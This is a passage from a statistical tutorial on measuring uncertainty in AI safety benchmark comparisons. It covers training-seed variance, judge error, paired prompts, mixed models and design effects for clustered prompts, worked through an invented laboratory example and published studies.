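Repeated sampling takes little compute, so there is more evidence about variation between responses. Larsen drew 876 prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and collected 20 responses to each from four model checkpoints, varying only the sampling seed and temperature. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 responses. Because Larsen did not retrain the models, these figures don't measure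 variation between training runs.

They also sound more alarming than they are for an average score. One different label out of 20 counts as a change, and some changes come from mixing temperatures. At a fixed temperature of 1.0, with five responses per prompt, labels changed on 13 to 24% of prompts. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, but on average 92.6% of its five labels matched the most common label for the prompt. The variance of its labels on a typical prompt can therefore be no more than about 0.074. With one response to each of 876 prompts, the resulting standard error is at most

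$$\sqrt{\frac{0.074}{876}} = 0.009$$

or 0.9 percentage points.

A single response is a less reliable guide to a particular prompt than to an average over many prompts. For Llama, one response matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. An auditor who needs to know whether a model will comply with one dangerous request should sample it repeatedly, but repeated sampling helps much less when comparing averages over hundreds of prompts.

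The choice of prompts can matter more. Larsen sorted the prompts into topics by keyword. The compliance rate on the 112 copyright requests was 45.9%, and labels were unstable on 89% of them. Those requests account for 5.9 points of the average compliance rate over all 876 prompts. Labels for the 15 self-harm requests were almost perfectly stable. A team that considered copyright outside the scope of a safety test would have reported a different score for the same model.

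Some researchers resample responses because they can't retrain. Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, fine-tuned models on safer and more helpful versions of the models' own answers. They didn't have the compute to retrain all seven models with several seeds, so they generated five responses to each of 50 prompts from two of the fine-tuned models. The share of responses that a judge preferred to the original model's answer varied by a few percentage points between samples, much less than most of the improvements they reported.

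This makes it unlikely that their results are due to luck in sampling the responses. Manoranjan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't replace retraining, and the Korean experiment illustrates why. The spread between its training seeds was about 50 times the change from evaluating one checkpoint again. That ratio is uncertain because it depends on a single repeated evaluation, but a small spread between samples doesn't guarantee a small spread between training runs.

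### Judge error

The average non-refusal rate in the 150-model experiment was 0.528 according to labels from the judge, WildGuard. Chang and colleagues audited the labels and revised the rate to 0.278, with a 95% interval from 0.230 to 0.324. WildGuard had often labeled refusals of jailbreak prompts as non-refusals.

More data would not have corrected this. Let $q$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of failures that the judge labels correctly, and $f$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly labels as failures. The rate it reports will be close to

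$$sq + f(1-q)$$

however many training runs, prompts and responses the researchers add. Larger samples reduce the random variation around this value, but they don't change $s$ or $f$.

If WildGuard recognized every genuine non-refusal ($s = 1$), the two averages imply that $f$ was about 0.35. When two methods have the same $s$ and $f$, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by $s - f$, which would be 0.65 here. A true difference of 6 points would appear as 3.9 points. The methods would still be ranked correctly, provided the judge is better than guessing.

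The order can be wrong if the judge makes more errors on one method's responses than on the other's. Suppose both methods have a true rate of 0.278, but $f$ is 0.35 for method A and 0.30 for method B, perhaps because B's refusals are more direct. Method B will appear 3.6 points safer. With enough data, the standard error becomes small enough to make this false difference statistically significant.

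Judge error can also distort measurements of variation. Two models from the same base checkpoint often give nearly identical responses, and a judge that makes the same mistake on both will make them seem more alike. To check for this, two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's labels. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for models that shared a pretraining run than for models that shared only a dataset. The judge's labels for the same responses gave a difference of 0.203. The effect is therefore real in these four models, though judge error may have inflated it.

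The comparison between DACE and MAGIC shows how much a choice of judge can change a result that seems secure across training seeds. The judge for the main results, Qwen3Guard, had also provided the reward during training. Yu and colleagues therefore evaluated a DACE checkpoint with two judges that had played no part in its training, and compared it with MAGIC's published results for the same judges. On the 2,000 jailbreak prompts, the attack success rates were:

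| Judge | MAGIC | DACE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 19.8% | 6.8% | 13.0 points |
| WildGuard | 46.7% | 25.7% | 21.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 25.7% | 0.5 points |

Yu and colleagues accept that the near-zero failure rates in their main results come from using the training judge, but argue that the ranking of the methods still holds. DACE had the lower attack success rate in 22 of 24 comparisons across two base models, six tests and the two independent judges. On this test, though, its lead nearly disappears with GPT-4o. The standard deviations across seeds did not show this, because every training run in that check had the same judge.

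Researchers can estimate $s$ and $f$ by having people label a random sample of each method's responses without knowing which method produced them. The researchers need enough labels to estimate the error rates separately for each method, because applying a single correction to both would leave the false 3.6-point difference in place.

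## The standard error of a difference when seeds and prompts are both sampled

Suppose the judge makes the same errors on both methods' responses, so its labels favour neither. The measured difference between the methods is still uncertain because other training runs, prompts and responses could have given a different result. For the invented laboratory, this variation gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.63 when we treat every label as independent.

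### The four terms

Let each method have $n_s$ checkpoints trained with separate seeds, and let every checkpoint give $n_r$ responses to each of the same $n_p$ prompts. A method's average score is its true mean plus the averages of its seed effects, prompt effects, interactions and residuals. Subtracting method B's average from method A's gives

$$\bar Y_A - \bar Y_B = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\bar S_A - \bar S_B) + (\bar P_A - \bar P_B) + (\overline{SP}_A - \overline{SP}_B) + (\bar e_A - \bar e_B)$$

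The researchers want to know $\mu_A - \mu_B$, and everything after it is error. If the four errors are independent, their variances add.

The average seed effect of one method is the mean of $n_s$ independent values, so its variance is $\sigma^2_S/n_s$. The training runs are unpaired, so the two methods' seed variances add. The same reasoning applies to the interactions, with $n_s n_p$ values per method, and to the residuals, with $n_s n_p n_r$. Prompts work differently because both methods answer the same ones. All that matters is how much the methods' prompt effects differ on each prompt, $P_{Ai} - P_{Bi}$. If $\sigma^2_\Delta$ is the variance of that difference across prompts, the variance of the estimated difference between the methods is

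$$\frac{\sigma^2_{S,A} + \sigma^2_{S,B}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_\Delta}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{SP,A} + \sigma^2_{SP,B}}{n_s n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{e,A} + \sigma^2_{e,B}}{n_s n_p n_r}$$

In the invented example, each method has a seed variance of 0.0009, an interaction variance of 0.02 and a residual variance of 0.10, and $\sigma^2_\Delta$ is 0.04. The seed variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs, slightly less than the 3.44 points that Chang and colleagues measured.

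| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seeds | (0.0009 + 0.0009) / 5 | 0.00036 | 72% |
| Prompts | 0.04 / 400 | 0.00010 | 20% |
| Seed-by-prompt interaction | (0.02 + 0.02) / 2,000 | 0.00002 | 4% |
| Responses and judge noise | (0.10 + 0.10) / 10,000 | 0.00002 | 4% |
| Total | | 0.00050 | |

The standard error is $\sqrt{0.0005} = 0.022$, or 2.2 points. For a single response, the residual variance is more than 100 times the seed variance, but after averaging it contributes only 4% of the total variance. Similarly, Messing found that when a judge rated the same response repeatedly on a safety benchmark, the ratings varied a lot for individual items, but this judge noise made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score.

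Leaving out the terms that a narrower claim holds fixed gives the standard error for that claim:

| Claim | Terms included | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These ten checkpoints on these 400 prompts | Responses | 0.4 points |
| These ten checkpoints on prompts of this kind | Prompts, interaction, responses | 1.2 points |
| The two methods on these 400 prompts | Seeds, interaction, responses | 2.0 points |
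| The two methods on prompts of this kind | All four | 2.2 points |

Whether two language models differ significantly can depend on whether the claim is about a fixed benchmark or the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report* (2026), some pairs differ significantly only on the fixed benchmark.

The prompt term assumes that the 400 prompts are independent. The laboratory made them from only 80 templates, so the correct value is probably larger.

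### What shared prompts remove

If each method had answered its own 400 prompts, the prompt term would be the sum of the two prompt variances divided by 400. The total variance of a label is 0.21 for method A and 0.1824 for method B. Subtracting the other three components leaves prompt variances of 0.0891 and 0.0615. Separate prompt sets would therefore raise the prompt term from 0.0001 to 0.1506/400, or 0.00038, and the standard error would be 2.8 points.

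Miller gives the general rule for two models that answer the same $n$ questions. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are their expected scores on a question, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}$$

Using the same questions for both models reduces the variance of the difference when the models tend to score low on the same ones. If their expected scores have equal variances and there is no response noise, the variance of the difference falls by a fraction equal to the correlation between those scores, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller works through this case and reports a reduction of one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12.) In the invented example, the correlation between the two methods' prompt effects is about 0.75.

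Results from two real safety methods may agree less than that. Chang and colleagues compared models trained on two different sets of safety data, starting from different pretraining runs. The models' non-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.470 across prompts, compared with 0.814 when the safety data were the same. The correlation was 0.684 on the jailbreaks from HarmBench but only 0.339 on those from WildJailbreak, possibly because one of the safety datasets included WildJailbreak's training examples. If so, shared prompts help least when only one method's training data includes similar prompts.

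Miller calculates the paired standard error by taking the difference between the two models' scores on each question and dividing the standard deviation of those differences by $\sqrt{n}$. The invented laboratory could do the same with each method's average rate on each prompt. The 400 differences would have a variance of about 0.056, giving a standard error of 1.2 points.

This is the correct standard error for the ten existing checkpoints, but it doesn't include the variation from retraining. An unusually safe training run lowers a method's rate by the same amount on every prompt. That shifts all 400 differences equally and leaves their spread unchanged, so Miller's formula does not capture it, however many prompts there are.

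### What paired training runs would remove

The laboratory could also have applied both methods to the same five base checkpoints. This would have reduced the seed term by $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(S_A, S_B)/n_s$. If the two methods' seed effects had a correlation of 0.63, as estimated earlier for models that share a base checkpoint, the seed term would fall from 0.00036 to 0.00013 and the standard error from 2.2 to about 1.7 points.

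Pairing can also reduce the interaction term, because both methods may inherit some of the same weaknesses. When Chang and colleagues changed the safety data but kept the pretraining run, the correlation across prompts was 0.558 rather than 0.470. The interaction term is only 4% of the variance in the example, so reducing it makes little difference.

### One checkpoint per method

Suppose the laboratory had trained only one checkpoint with each method and had again measured a difference of 6 points on 400 prompts with five responses each. For a claim about these two checkpoints on prompts of this kind, the variance is

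$$\frac{0.04}{400} + \frac{0.02 + 0.02}{400} + \frac{0.10 + 0.10}{2{,}000} = 0.0003$$

The standard error is 1.7 points, the 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 9.4 points, and the p-value is about 0.0005. This is strong evidence that the checkpoints differ. Someone deciding which to release could reasonably choose the one trained with method B.

For a claim about the methods, the variance must also include the seed variance, 0.0009 + 0.0009, which raises the total to 0.0021. The standard error becomes 4.6 points, the interval runs from −3.0 to 15.0 points, and the p-value is 0.19. The same labels are therefore weak evidence that the methods differ. More prompts would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 4.2 points.

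With only one checkpoint per method, the laboratory would have had to take the value of 0.0009 from another experiment. Drawing conclusions about methods by comparing single checkpoints in effect means assuming that the seed variance is zero.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is not a safety study, describes a team that discovered its earlier comparisons relied on the assumption that training the same model twice would give the same score. When the team repeated one training procedure with new seeds but the same data and settings, the variance from training was roughly twice the variance behind the usual error bar. The total variance was therefore about three times what that error bar covers, and the correct standard error was about 1.7 times as large.

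### Estimating the components

The variance components are given in the invented example, but in practice researchers have to estimate them. This is easiest in a *balanced* experiment, where every checkpoint answers every prompt the same number of times. *Analysis of variance* then summarizes the data from one method in four *mean squares*:

- $MS_E$ is the variance of the labels that one checkpoint received on one prompt, averaged over all checkpoints and prompts.
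- $MS_{SP}$ measures how far each checkpoint's rate on each prompt departs from what its overall average and the prompt's average would predict.
- $MS_S$ is the variance of the checkpoints' averages, multiplied by $n_p n_r$.
- $MS_P$ is the variance of the prompts' averages, multiplied by $n_s n_r$.

Each mean square includes more than one source of variation. A checkpoint's average, for instance, depends on its seed effect but also on its interactions and residuals. The expected values show how to separate them:

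| Mean square | Expected value | Method A in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $MS_E$ | $\sigma^2_e$ | 0.10 |
| $MS_{SP}$ | $\sigma^2_e + n_r\sigma^2_{SP}$ | 0.20 |
| $MS_S$ | $\sigma^2_e + n_r\sigma^2_{SP} + n_p n_r\sigma^2_S$ | 2.00 |
| $MS_P$ | $\sigma^2_e + n_r\sigma^2_{SP} + n_s n_r\sigma^2_P$ | 2.43 |

Subtracting one mean square from another isolates a component. The estimate of the seed variance is

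$$\hat\sigma^2_S = \frac{MS_S - MS_{SP}}{n_p n_r} = \frac{2.00 - 0.20}{2{,}000} = 0.0009$$

Estimating the prompt-difference variance $\sigma^2_\Delta$ requires data from both methods. The 400 differences between the methods' average rates have a variance of 0.056, but some of that comes from interactions and residuals. Subtracting that part, $(MS_{SP,A} + MS_{SP,B})/(n_s n_r) = 0.40/25 = 0.016$, leaves 0.04.

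Researchers who need only the standard error don't have to estimate the seed, interaction and residual variances separately, because the variance of a method's checkpoint averages already reflects all three. In the example, this variance is 0.001 for each method's five checkpoints. Dividing the sum of the two variances by five gives 0.0004, and adding $\sigma^2_\Delta/400$, or 0.0001, gives the same total variance of 0.0005.

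This way of separating the sources of variation in a score comes from *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for test scores and ratings. Researchers first estimate the variance from each source, then divide these variances by the numbers of seeds, prompts and responses in a proposed design to predict its precision. Li and Ni explain why the analysis should be crossed, so that it tracks which seed or wording produced each score. A simpler analysis would mix shifts that affect every item with ordinary noise, and adding items reduces only the noise.

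### Seeds and maps in a simulated world

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, applied these estimators to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. He trained two kinds of agent, one using a network with memory and one using a network without it, to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world. He trained 30 agents of each kind with different seeds, tested them on the same 64 maps, and replayed every agent three more times on each map. The design is similar to that of a safety evaluation, with the maps corresponding to prompts and the replays to repeated responses.

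The agents with memory succeeded 84.0% of the time and those without it 58.9%. For the agents without memory, the variance components were 0.0032 for seeds, 0.091 for maps, 0.018 for the interaction and 0.131 for replay noise. As in the invented example, the seed component is the smallest for a single attempt. But averaging over 64 maps reduces replay noise to 0.002 and the interaction to 0.0003, so seeds become the main reason that agents' scores differ. Replay noise accounted for 37% of the variance between the scores of agents without memory, 16% for agents with memory, and 25% of the variance of the difference between the two kinds.

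The term for maps matters if the claim extends beyond the 64 maps that Reveron-Fonseca tested. He calculated that 21 seeds would be enough to estimate the difference to within 5 points on those maps, but that he would need 178 seeds for a claim about new maps. These figures imply that $\sigma^2_\Delta$ is about 0.037. With 64 maps, that variation alone would give a 95% interval of about ±4.7 points, so training more agents could hardly narrow the interval further.

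Reveron-Fonseca paired the agents by seed number, but this seems to have added almost no precision. The standard deviations across seeds were 8.7 and 8.2 points, so if the runs were independent, their differences would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. The reported interval for the difference implies about the same value.

He also analysed a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task. About 76% of the variance in this verdict was evaluation noise, and replaying the 30 saved agents with memory changed the verdict for 8 of them. Safety researchers who reduce each checkpoint's score to pass or fail before comparing methods risk the same loss of information.

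### Negative variances and few training runs

The seed variance is estimated by subtraction, so the estimate can be negative even though a variance can't be. This happens when the checkpoints' averages are, by chance, closer together than we would expect from the interactions and residuals. Reveron-Fonseca reports such estimates as zero, which is common practice.

A negative estimate is more likely with fewer seeds. If the effects are normally distributed, the invented laboratory has about a 2% chance of a negative estimate for a given method with five seeds, and a 10% chance with three. If the standard deviation between training runs were 1 point instead of 3, the chances would be 26% with five seeds and 39% with three. An estimate of zero from a few seeds is therefore poor evidence that retraining makes no difference.

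Li and Ni encountered the same problem with real data. They measured how difficult images were for a classifier, using two training seeds and about 500 images per class. They then estimated reliability, the share of the variation between images that would reappear with a new seed, and some estimates were as low as −0.06. Even with that many images, two seeds were too few to separate a small signal from noise.

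Positive estimates are also imprecise. With five training runs, a 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Pooling the two methods' estimates narrows the interval to about 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate, but only if the methods' true variances are equal.

Comparing two variance components can take a lot of data. In the 150-model experiment, Chang and colleagues estimated that the variance between base models exceeded the variance between post-training seeds by 3.1 squared percentage points. The 95% interval ran from −0.6 to 6.9, so they could not determine which was larger.

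### Confidence intervals with few seeds

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate assumes that the standard error is known accurately. With few seeds it isn't, and it will be too small in experiments where the checkpoints happen to score close together. A *t distribution* allows for this by giving wider intervals. Its shape depends on the *degrees of freedom*, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the variance. Comparing two methods with $n_s$ checkpoints each gives $2(n_s - 1)$ degrees of freedom if their variances are equal.

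| Checkpoints per method | Degrees of freedom | Standard errors on either side | True coverage when using 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.78 | 88% |
| 5 | 8 | 2.31 | 91% |
| 10 | 18 | 2.10 | 93% |

These figures are exact when the whole standard error comes from the spread between checkpoints. In the invented example, 80% of the variance comes from that spread and the rest from differences across 400 prompts. The laboratory can estimate the prompt variance well, so using eight degrees of freedom is slightly cautious. The 95% interval is 6 points plus or minus 5.2, or 0.8 to 11.2 points, and the p-value is 0.028. Using 1.96 standard errors would give an interval of 1.6 to 10.4 points and a p-value of 0.007.

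The evidence still favours method B, but it is much weaker than the p-value of $10^{-21}$ suggested. The true difference could be less than 1 point or more than 10.

Pairing the runs on five base checkpoints would reduce the standard error by about a quarter, but it would leave only four degrees of freedom, so the half-width of the interval would shrink by less, from 5.2 to 4.6 points.

When the variances may differ, *Welch's method* estimates each one separately and reduces the degrees of freedom to compensate. For example, in Yu and colleagues' comparison of DACE and MAGIC, the two methods' standard deviations across three seeds were 0.7 and 1.6 points. With so few runs, a ratio at least this large would occur about a third of the time even if the true values were equal, so we can't tell from these data whether pooling the variances is safe. Welch's method gives a 95% interval of roughly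 10 to 16 points for DACE's advantage under the training judge on the fixed benchmark, compared with 11 to 15 when we use 1.96 standard errors. Both intervals are well above zero.

### Mixed models

Real experiments are often unbalanced because some responses are unusable or some prompts receive more responses than others. A *mixed model* can estimate the same components from incomplete data. It has *fixed effects*, such as the average difference between the methods, and *random effects* for sources that the researchers treat as samples. The random effects are crossed when every checkpoint answers the same prompts. In the notation of lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the model for the invented experiment is

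`unsafe ~ method + (1 | checkpoint) + (method | prompt) + (1 | checkpoint:prompt)`

The `checkpoint` term estimates the seed variance, and the last term estimates the interaction. The term `(method | prompt)` lets the difference between the methods vary from prompt to prompt, with variance $\sigma^2_\Delta$. With the simpler term `(1 | prompt)`, the model would treat each prompt as affecting both methods equally, and the standard error would lose most of its prompt term.

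Every checkpoint also needs its own label. If the seeds for each method are numbered from 1 to 5 and the analyst uses those numbers as labels, the software will treat unrelated checkpoints with the same number as one checkpoint and wrongly pair their scores.

The usual fitting method is *restricted maximum likelihood*. It finds the variance components that make the data most probable, after allowing for the methods' averages also being estimates. In a balanced experiment it gives the same answers as analysis of variance, provided none of the variance estimates from that analysis is negative. Messing uses it with lme4 for a model that treats items and prompt wordings as random, and temperatures and models as fixed.

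If a model leaves out an interaction, that interaction becomes part of the residual. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits separate effects for brand, language, provider and prompt, but no interactions, and warns that the residual therefore contains interactions and other structure as well as noise between repeated responses. A safety researcher who mistook such a residual for response noise would expect to remove it by sampling more responses per prompt, but the extra responses would reduce the noise without reducing the interactions.

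A mixed model can't make up for having too few training runs. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends averaging the observations within each group when the claim concerns the groups. For a claim about methods on a fixed benchmark, this means comparing the checkpoints' averages. When there are few groups, Lin also advises bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses. Some software reports only z-scores, which don't account for the small number of groups, so researchers with five checkpoints per method should request t-based results or resample whole checkpoints.

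### The logistic form for safe and unsafe labels

The linear model treats a label of 0 or 1 as if it were an ordinary measurement. It can predict a failure rate below 0 or above 1, and it assumes the same residual variance everywhere, although a label's variance, $p(1-p)$, shrinks as the rate approaches 0 or 1. A *logistic mixed model* avoids both problems by adding the effects on the log-odds scale:

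$$\log\frac{p_{asi}}{1 - p_{asi}} = \beta_a + S_{as} + P_{ai} + (SP)_{asi}$$

Here $p_{asi}$ is the probability that a checkpoint responds unsafely to a prompt. There is no separate residual variance, because this probability determines how much the labels vary. The same seed effect now changes the unsafe response rate substantially on a prompt that gets unsafe responses half the time, and very little on one that almost never does.

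The coefficient $\beta_a$ describes a typical prompt and training run, not the average over all of them. Suppose $\beta_A$ is −2 and the combined random effects have a standard deviation of 2. The typical failure rate is then 12%, but the average is about 22%, because the model fails very often on a minority of prompts. If method B lowers the log-odds by 0.5, the typical rate falls by 4.3 points and the average rate by 5.2.

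To report a difference in average rates, researchers need to convert the model's results back to probabilities and average over the random effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) does this by simulation. It compares people's performance on biology questions under different conditions, with random effects for participants and questions. The participants correspond to checkpoints, since each one answers many questions. The fallback for models that failed to fit was ordinary regression with standard errors that allow for repeated answers.

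Logistic mixed models belong to a larger family that *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends for language model benchmarks. In tests on 22 language models, this approach gave narrower intervals for performance on similar questions than simple averages did. The extra precision depends on further assumptions about the data, so researchers need to check that the statistical model fits.

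Linear and logistic models often give similar results when failure rates are well away from 0 and 1. Messing tried both on a benchmark where models answered about 84% of questions correctly. Differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance with the linear model and 71.4% with the logistic one, although the share due to prompt wording rose from 2.7% with the linear model to 6.1% with the logistic one. With failure rates of 30% and 24%, the hypothetical laboratory can use the linear formula and check it against a logistic model.

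## Prompts that are not independent of one another

The invented laboratory's 400 prompts come from only 80 templates. Five requests with the same role-play wording may all get past one method's refusals but not the other's. If so, the 400 prompts provide less evidence than 400 unrelated ones would, and the standard error of 2.2 points is too small.

A *cluster* is a group of prompts whose scores tend to move together, usually because they have a common origin. Benchmark writers create clusters when they insert many requests into one template, or reword or translate one request several times. MGSM, a test of mathematical reasoning, contains the same 250 problems in ten languages. Reading tests such as DROP ask several questions about the same passage.

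Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster. The laboratory's calculation already accounts for this because its equation gives every prompt its own effect. A test set can have both kinds of dependence, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow fine-tuning, puts each prompt, its paraphrases and all their responses in one cluster. One of its test sets had 195 entries but only 75 distinct prompts.

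### The design effect

Suppose there are $n$ prompts in clusters of $m$. The difference between the two methods' rates has variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts, and any two prompts in the same cluster have differences with correlation $\rho$. The variance of a cluster's average combines $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

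There are $n/m$ independent clusters, so the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

The part outside the brackets is the variance for independent prompts. The part inside is the *design effect*. Clustering multiplies the variance by this factor and the standard error by its square root. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys and defines $\rho$ as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters.

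Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate. It equals $n$ when the correlation within clusters is zero and falls to the number of clusters when the correlation is one, because all prompts in a cluster then give the same result.

If the method differences for the laboratory's five prompts per template have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 400 prompts are equivalent to about 133 independent ones. The prompt term rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003, the total variance from 0.0005 to 0.0007, and the standard error from 2.2 to 2.65 points.

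The degrees of freedom also change. Of the total variance, 0.0004 comes from the spread between checkpoints, which has eight degrees of freedom, and 0.0003 from the 80 templates, which have 79. A standard approximation due to Satterthwaite combines them:

$$\frac{(0.0004 + 0.0003)^2}{0.0004^2/8 + 0.0003^2/79} \approx 23$$

The 95% interval for the 6-point difference is then about 0.5 to 11.5 points, with a p-value of about 0.03. With the more cautious eight degrees of freedom used earlier, the interval would be −0.1 to 12.1 points. The evidence for method B is not strong, because the interval includes zero under one of these reasonable approximations but not the other.

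The seed-by-prompt interaction may also be clustered by template. Chang and colleagues found that a new pretraining seed usually changes which of 91 templates works best, so a checkpoint's weaknesses probably extend to several prompts from the same template. A within-template correlation of 0.5 in the interaction would raise the laboratory's standard error slightly further, to 2.72 points.

Even a small correlation between prompts in the same cluster greatly reduces the effective sample size when the cluster is large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that safety benchmarks often contain many prompts from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. When cluster sizes vary, using the average size for $m$ underestimates the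 design effect. A better value is the sum of the squared sizes divided by the number of prompts. For one cluster of nine prompts and another of one, this gives 8.2 rather than 5.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individual people, applies the same calculation to repeated responses to a prompt. With 20 responses per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of 0.258, the design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 responses gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

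*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the formula against real scores. It used GSM-Symbolic, which makes variants of school maths problems by changing details in a template, and repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. One model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Variants of a template had a correlation of about 0.74, so the formula predicted that the standard deviation would be 2.8 times as large with ten templates. It was actually about 3.5 times as large, because a set of 100 templates used up a large share of those available, so its score varied less than the formula assumes.

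The effective sample size describes the variance of an average and isn't a count of trials. Kaur therefore warns against using it in an exact binomial interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modeling the correlation directly.

### Clustered standard errors

The design effect formula works best when clusters are similar in size and one correlation describes them all. Miller recommends a *clustered standard error*, which needs neither condition. Let $u_{i,c}$ be the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$ minus the average of all $n$ scores. Then

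$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{naive}}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_{i<j}u_{i,c}\,u_{j,c}}$$

The sum covers every pair of different questions in the same cluster. If both questions in a pair tend to score on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Squaring the ratio between them gives the design effect, from which the effective number of questions follows:

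| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Design effect | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, another reading test, but only about a third as many effective questions. It has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three or four in RACE-H, and the ratios also imply a higher correlation within passages. These benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, so the table shows how widely the adjustment can vary, but not how large it would be for a set of harmful requests.

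For a comparison on the same prompts, Miller applies the method to the differences. If $d_{i,c}$ is the difference between the two methods' rates on a prompt and $\bar d$ is the average difference, his formula is equivalent to

$$SE_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (d_{i,c}-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

To compute the clustered standard error, researchers subtract the average difference from each prompt's difference, add the results within each cluster and square each total. They then add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of prompts.

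When clusters are equal in size, this is almost the same as averaging the differences within each template and treating those averages as the data. The invented laboratory would have 80 averages with a variance of 0.0272. Dividing by 80 gives a squared standard error of 0.00034, so the standard error is 1.8 points instead of the 1.2 it found by treating prompts as independent. This standard error applies to the ten existing checkpoints. A claim about the methods also needs the seed term of 0.00036, which brings the total variance to 0.0007.

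A researcher who estimated the correlation from the measured differences would find about 0.36 rather than 0.5, because each measured difference includes interactions and response noise, which this example treats as independent between prompts. Either correlation gives the right answer when multiplied by the matching variance, which is the prompt variance of 0.04 for 0.5 and the measured variance of 0.056 for 0.36. The clustered formula avoids mismatching the two because it uses the measured differences throughout.

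A mixed model can handle clusters too. In the lme4 formula for the laboratory's data, the extra terms would be

`(method | template) + (1 | checkpoint:template)`

The first lets the difference between methods vary by template, and the second lets each checkpoint have its own weaknesses to particular templates. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares this approach with Miller's. The mixed model estimates one between-cluster variance for all clusters, so it is only an approximation when some clusters contain near-duplicates and others contain varied prompts. Miller's formula does not assume that clusters are alike in this respect, so a large difference between the two standard errors suggests that they are not.

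### The correlation between differences

When two methods are compared on the same prompts, clustering affects the comparison only if the differences between their scores are correlated within clusters. Suppose one template raises both methods' unsafe-response rates by 30 points on every request. Each method's scores on that template's prompts will be well above its average, so its scores will be highly correlated within the template. Subtracting one method's rate from the other's removes the 30 points, and the differences may be nearly uncorrelated.

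Applying a design effect from a single model's score to a comparison on shared prompts would therefore be a mistake. *Who Gets Named* explains that its models all answered the same prompts, which made comparisons between them more precise, so multiplying the variance of those comparisons by the design effect for separate prompts would have changed the standard error in the wrong direction.

An experiment on judges shows how little clustering can matter for differences. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested whether 25 language models used as judges gave the same verdict when the instructions were reworded. For each item, they compared a judge's agreement across two wordings with its agreement when the same wording was repeated. Their 880 items came from fewer source records:

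| Task | Items | Source records |
|---|---|---|
| Judging coherence | 250 | 92 documents |
| Judging factual accuracy | 250 | 125 questions |
| Judging relevance | 250 | 50 topics |
| Choosing the better response | 130 | 68 questions |

Resampling whole source records instead of individual items widened no confidence interval by more than 0.002, on a scale where the average effects ranged from about 0.04 to 0.18, and changed no conclusion. This is probably because each score is the difference between agreement under reworded instructions and agreement under repeated instructions for the same item. A topic that is hard to judge lowers both, so much of its effect cancels out.

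Their first attempt at this check was wrong for two of the four tasks. The program inferred the groups from the items' names, so it treated every factual-accuracy and preference item as if it came from a separate source. The corrected program uses a field in the dataset that records the true sources. Benchmark builders can prevent such errors by storing the template, request and source document with every prompt.

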